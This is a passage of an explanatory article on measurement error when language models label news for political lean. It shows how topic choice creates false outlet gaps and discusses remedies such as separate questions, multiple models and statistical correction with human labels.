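| Social justice stories (scored −2) | 30% | 5% |
| Border stories (scored +2) | 5% | 30% |
| Other stories (scored 0) | 65% | 65% |
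| Average score | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Outlet A's average is 0.30 × (−2) + 0.05 × 2 = −0.5, and outlet B's is +0.5. The outlets seem to be one point apart, although they differ only in the topics they cover.

Suppose the model also makes random errors, with a standard deviation of 2 points per article. With 100 articles from each outlet, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.4 to 1.6. With 10,000 articles from each, it runs from 0.94 to 1.06. The larger sample narrows the interval around a gap that doesn't exist.

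The same error can create a false trend. If an outlet raises its border coverage from 5% to 20% of its articles before an election, in place of stories that score 0, its average moves 0.3 points to the right even if its reporting stays neutral. Haider and colleagues found that outlets' lean fluctuated over time, which they attribute to outlets changing their reporting in response to major events. But a major event also changes which topics an outlet covers, so part of the fluctuation could come from the topic error.

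### Does averaging solve the problem?

The Media Bias Detector relies on averaging to reduce the effect of misclassified articles, but averaging fails for outlets A and B because the topic error isn't random. However, its ordering of outlets closely matches two older ones, which is evidence that its averages are sound.

One of those two matches is less informative than the other. One of the older orderings comes from a 2015 study of Facebook users by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic. Haider and colleagues describe such measures as based on consumption patterns. Conservatives may prefer an outlet because it covers the border a lot, so a measure based on an outlet's audience could confuse the topics it covers with how it covers them, just as a model might.

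The other ordering, by Budak, Goel and Rao, is much less prone to this confusion, because their readers rated only how each article treated each party. GPT-4o's averages matched this ordering slightly better than they matched the one from Facebook. This is good evidence that the Detector gets the order of outlets roughly right, since a large topic error unrelated to outlets' real lean would have weakened the match.

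An error that points in the same direction as outlets' real lean would not change their order, though. Suppose five outlets have true averages of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and each outlet's choice of topics moves the model's average 50% further from zero. The model's averages would be −1.5, −0.75, 0, 0.75 and 1.5. These correlate perfectly with the true averages, but every gap is 50% too large. A close match with an older ranking is therefore better evidence for the Detector's order of outlets than for the distances between them.

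An outlet ranking also can't validate the Detector's results for separate topics. Those results do contain some evidence in the Detector's favour, because they show Fox News leaning right on the environment. If topic alone determined GPT-4o's scores, Fox's environmental coverage should have come out as Democratic. Fox's treatment of the subject evidently outweighed any association between the environment and Democrats, although Fox might have scored even further right without that association.

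A topic error would have less effect on some of the Detector's other findings. Haider and colleagues report that headlines lean more Republican than the articles below them. A headline and its article share a topic, so the error could shift both scores, and equal shifts would cancel out in the comparison. But the shifts may not be equal, because only the headline prompt includes the topic. They also found that articles covering the election as a horse race outnumbered articles on all policy topics combined by more than four to one. That comparison doesn't use lean scores, so an error in those scores can't affect it.

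Haider and colleagues add that they can judge an outlet's neutrality only relative to other outlets, or to the same outlet at another time. Such comparisons help only if the error moves every outlet by the same amount, but it moves outlets A and B by different amounts.

### How often do label errors change conclusions?

Researchers have measured how often labelling errors of all kinds change a study's conclusions, but not how often this error does. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached using human labels.

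About 31% of conclusions were wrong when the most capable models labelled the data, and about half were wrong with the smallest models. The error rate also varied by task. It was 5% for detecting humour but over 65% for classifying ideology and framing with some models and prompts, and classifying political lean is closer to those two tasks than to detecting humour. Labelling errors hid real effects more often than they produced false ones. Even when researchers correctly detected an effect, their estimate of its size was often wrong.

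Some of the wrong conclusions involve small changes, so these rates sound worse than they are. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A shift from 0.04 to 0.06 makes a result non-significant even if the estimate hardly changes, and error rates approached 70% for results near this threshold. The false gap between outlets A and B is more serious, because it is large and would be highly significant.

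Baumann and colleagues also found that the usual precautions gave limited protection. Model accuracy accounted for only 8% of the variation in risk that they could explain, and prompt choice for less than 1%. Tasks on which human coders agreed closely were no safer than others. A researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by trying different models and a few rewordings of the prompt. This produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no effect. A researcher who adjusts a prompt until the outlets appear in the expected order might do something similar unintentionally.

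In *Data annotation with large language models* (2025), Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu had 15 models relabel the texts from 14 political science studies, then reran the original analyses. The original labels came from people or from older trained classifiers. In a summary of the paper, Yang (2025) reports that the results varied widely between models and often changed the studies' conclusions. According to *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, a page of notes on the paper, 37% of the new estimates differed from the original in sign or significance. With the same prompt and data, some estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive depending on the model.

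Agreement on the labels was also low. In *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025)*, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 between models and the original labels, and from 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of models. Models did better on tasks with explicit evidence in the text than on tasks that required inference.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) revisits a 2019 study by Rozenas and Stukal of how autocratic governments manipulate economic news. The study's key measure was whether reports mentioned Russian officials more in connection with good news or bad news. Labels from two of eight models reversed the original conclusion, implying that reports blamed officials for bad news more than they credited them for good news.

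The original labels may be wrong in some of these cases. Nakamura and colleagues found that much of the disagreement between models and people came from unclear texts and codebooks. When they clarified the codebook for one task, agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students, although two small older models did worse with the longer instructions. Part of the 37% may therefore reflect vague codebooks rather than bad models. Even so, a conclusion isn't reliable if it depends on how a person or a model reads a vague codebook.

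### Errors that point in one direction

Two audits of models' labels examined the direction of errors as well as their number. In the audit by Stolwijk and colleagues, models matched human coders' labels on rationality about 85% of the time. The audit also compared YouTube comments on satirical and other news videos. The human labels showed no significant difference in how rational the two groups of comments were, but the models' labels created one, as with outlets A and B. The labels from every combination of model and prompt showed more rational comments under satire, and in most cases the result differed significantly from the human one.

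Choosing the most accurate model might not have helped. Within individual concepts, including whether a comment was conservative, combinations with higher F1 scores tended to distort the comparison more. The researchers found no significant relationship when they pooled all the concepts, so it would be rash to conclude that better models are generally more biased. But a high F1 score does not rule out this error.

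*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models on tweets. People had labelled 67.5% of 280 tweets about abortion as against it. Zephyr labelled only 27.9% as against, and the other two models labelled 43.9% each. All three used the label for no stance too often, so a collection that was mostly opposed to abortion looked divided. This error is the opposite of reading a position into a plain report, so a remedy for one could make the other worse.

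Zephyr also estimated that 43.0% of another set of tweets were hate speech, exactly matching the human figure. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, but the two errors cancelled out in the total. The errors for outlets A and B would also cancel out if a researcher checked only their combined average. All three models that Kotte tested are much weaker than current ones, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to the size of current models' errors.

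### Asking about topic, stance and party separately

The simplest remedy is a sentence telling the model to ignore topic, but the evidence for it is discouraging. Models still reacted to party names when Vallejo Vera and Driggers told them not to, and none of Kotte's four prompts fixed the errors in all three models.

A better approach is to stop asking for a single lean score. The researcher can instead ask the model:

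1. What is the article's main topic?
2. Does the article itself favour a position on that topic, and if so, which one?
3. How does it treat Democrats?
4. How does it treat Republicans?

The researcher then calculates lean from the answers with a fixed rule. Under the party definition, the rule uses only the last two answers. Under the viewpoint definition, it also uses a table, written in advance, of which party holds which position. The rule never uses the topic, and anyone who disagrees with the table can change it without running the model again.

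Correct answers would show that no article from outlet A or B takes a position or favours a party. They would also show that A covers social justice six times as often as B, and that B covers the border six times as often as A. Selection bias would then appear in the topic counts instead of being mistaken for political lean.

There is indirect evidence that asking separate questions works. It worked for the human readers in the study by Budak and colleagues. Haider and colleagues consider it simpler to label which party a sentence refers to than which party it favours, and they didn't score individual sentences for lean because those scores seemed unreliable. Yang and colleagues got better results on tasks with explicit evidence, which also suggests that narrower questions help.

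No published study seems to have run the direct test, which is to score the same plain reports with one lean question and with separate questions. Even with separate questions, a model that associates the border with Republicans could label a neutral report as taking a restrictive position. But it would at least have to name the position, which a human can check against the text. Researchers should also ask each question in a new session, since a model's first answer can influence its next one.

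### A "not applicable" option and fine-tuning

On many scales, 0 covers both articles that support two parties equally and articles that have nothing to do with either. A "not applicable" option separates the two and may also discourage partisan scores for articles about athletes and actors. The codebook has to explain when to use the option, because otherwise a model may score an article about the border just because the subject is political.

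Kotte's abortion results show the risk of this option. People labelled 16.1% of those tweets as having no stance, but the models used that label far more often and missed many tweets that opposed abortion. In the study by Ceron and colleagues, where the models had a clear neutral option, they also mislabelled more partisan articles as neutral than neutral articles as partisan. Researchers should therefore check a sample of the articles that a model marks "not applicable", as well as those it scores.

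Researchers also have to decide how to count articles to which lean doesn't apply. Suppose two outlets publish 100 articles each. The first has 20 that score +2, the second has 40 that score +1, and lean doesn't apply to the rest. If researchers count "not applicable" as 0, both outlets average +0.4. If they leave those articles out, the averages are +2 and +1. Reporting the share of articles with a score and the average of those scores separately is clearer.

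In Chatterjee's study, fine-tuning on human labels brought one model's response to coverage of Donald Trump close to that of the experts. To correct a topic error, the training set would need many plain reports on charged topics, labelled 0. Putting a few examples in the prompt is easier, but Yang reports that this made labels only slightly more reliable and that the benefit soon levelled off. Researchers who fine-tune a model need to set aside some human labels for testing, because the model will do better on the articles it was trained on.

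### Using several models

Several models can help researchers find difficult articles. Nakamura and colleagues gave each text to 13 models and measured how much they disagreed:

disagreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of models that answered yes. The result is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. On the tasks where the three students agreed most overall, disagreement between models averaged 0.075 for texts on which the students were unanimous and 0.250 for texts that divided them. Five political scientists also labelled texts from two of the studies. They agreed 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most and 60% of the time on those where the models agreed least.

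The researchers propose reviewing such texts by hand and improving the codebook until changes no longer help. For articles that remain ambiguous, they suggest reporting a range. Suppose a study measures what share of 1,000 articles favours Republicans. Reviewers find that 100 are ambiguous, and the model labels 160 of the other 900 as favouring Republicans. The true share is then between 16%, if none of the ambiguous articles favour Republicans, and 26%, if all of them do.

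This range is correct only if the labels on the clear articles are right. If all 13 models scored a plain border report as Republican, their disagreement would be 0 and the report would look clear. Nakamura and colleagues also have people judge how ambiguous a random subset is, which might catch some of these cases. A majority vote among models would not catch them, because most of the models would make the same error.

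Models seem to share errors, as Stolwijk and colleagues found with the harder YouTube comments. Rerunning an analysis with several models is still worthwhile, because a result that changes from one model to the next is fragile. A result that stays the same could be right, or the models could all associate the topic with the same party.

### Statistical correction

Statistical correction uses human labels on a random sample to estimate the model's average error, then removes that error from the result for the whole collection. The two best-known methods are prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) explains that both are designed to give valid estimates from imperfect labels.

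Suppose a model gives thousands of articles on social justice an average score of −2.1. Human raters score 100 of them, chosen at random, and their scores are 1.8 points higher than the model's on average. Prediction-powered inference adds this difference to the model's average:

corrected average = −2.1 + 1.8 = −0.3

If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 1.5 / √100 = 0.15. The model's average covers so many articles that its uncertainty is negligible. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0, so coverage that looked clearly Democratic turns out to be close to neutral.

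This correction works even if the model is badly wrong, provided the sample is random and the human scores are right. But the estimate becomes less precise as the model's errors vary more from article to article. If those errors had a standard deviation of 3, the standard error would double to 0.3.

Sometimes the model's labels don't help. If nearly all the articles are plain reports, the human scores might have a standard deviation of only 1. Averaging those 100 scores alone would then give a standard error of 0.10, lower than the corrected estimate's 0.15. A refinement called PPI++ gives the model's labels less weight when they add little information.

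Design-based supervised learning makes the correction article by article, which allows researchers to use the corrected scores in other analyses, such as regressions. In its simplest form, each article gets this score:

corrected score = model's score + (human score − model's score) / probability of selection

The second part applies only to articles that people have scored. If the researcher samples 100 of 5,000 articles at random, each article has a 0.02 probability of selection. A sampled article that the model scored −3 and a person scored 0 then gets the value −3 + 3 / 0.02 = 147. That number is meaningless for a single article, but the large corrections in the sample make up for the uncorrected errors in the other articles, so the average comes out right. The researcher can sample more heavily from topics where they expect errors, as long as they know each article's probability of selection.

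### Correcting the right comparison

A single correction for the whole collection can leave a false gap between outlets. The model's average error across outlets A and B is 0, so the correction changes nothing and the outlets remain one point apart. To remove the gap, the researcher could estimate the error in each outlet separately, then add about 0.5 to A and subtract about 0.5 from B. Correcting each topic separately would also work if the model makes the same error on that topic in both outlets.

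Separate corrections need more human labels. With 100 labeled articles from each outlet and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the differences, the standard error of the corrected gap is about 0.21. If the outlets really differed by 0.4 points, the study would fail to detect this about half the time. With 300 articles from each, it would detect it about nine times in ten.

These numbers fit Yang's warning that design-based supervised learning often needs at least 600 to 1,000 human labels to reduce bias without losing too much precision. Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off. Correction brought false positives down to the intended level but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using only 100 human labels gave a false positive rate of about 10%, while combining human and model labels without correction gave 30% to 40%. A few hundred careful human labels may be enough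 for a study with one simple question.

Still, correction can fix a result that would otherwise be badly wrong. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports a dataset in which human labels gave a negative relationship between two variables. Labels from each of the ten generative models gave a positive one, and eight of those results were statistically significant. After correction with design-based supervised learning, which used human labels for only 10% or 20% of the texts, the estimates matched the human result for every model. In another task, on whether articles conveyed a political threat, the best models came close to the human result without correction.

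### When human labels contain the same error

Correction moves the model's results towards the human labels, even if those labels are wrong. Suppose the codebook doesn't tell the human raters to ignore topic, and they also give plain reports on social justice a score of about −2. The average difference between their scores and the model's will be close to 0, so the corrected average will stay near −2.1. Its confidence interval may be narrow, because the model and the raters agree closely. If only one of three raters counts topic, the average human score for a plain report will still be about two thirds of a point too low.

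Adding more raters doesn't fix this error. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target*, a study of labels for advertisements, treats both human and model labels as imperfect and proposes using a second, independent rater to account for human error. This can help when raters make unrelated mistakes, such as misreading different articles. But raters who all associate racial justice with Democrats make the same mistake, which violates the method's assumption that their errors are independent.

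Nakamura and colleagues object, more basically, that correction methods commonly assume each text has one correct label. A plain report on a charged topic has no single correct label until the codebook specifies whether topic counts as evidence of lean.

If researchers discover a flaw in the codebook after collecting the human labels, they can fix it with fairly little work. They can rewrite the codebook, have people score the same random sample again, and recalculate the correction. They can keep the model's original labels, even for a collection of 140,000 articles, because they can use the new human scores to measure how far those labels are from the new definition.
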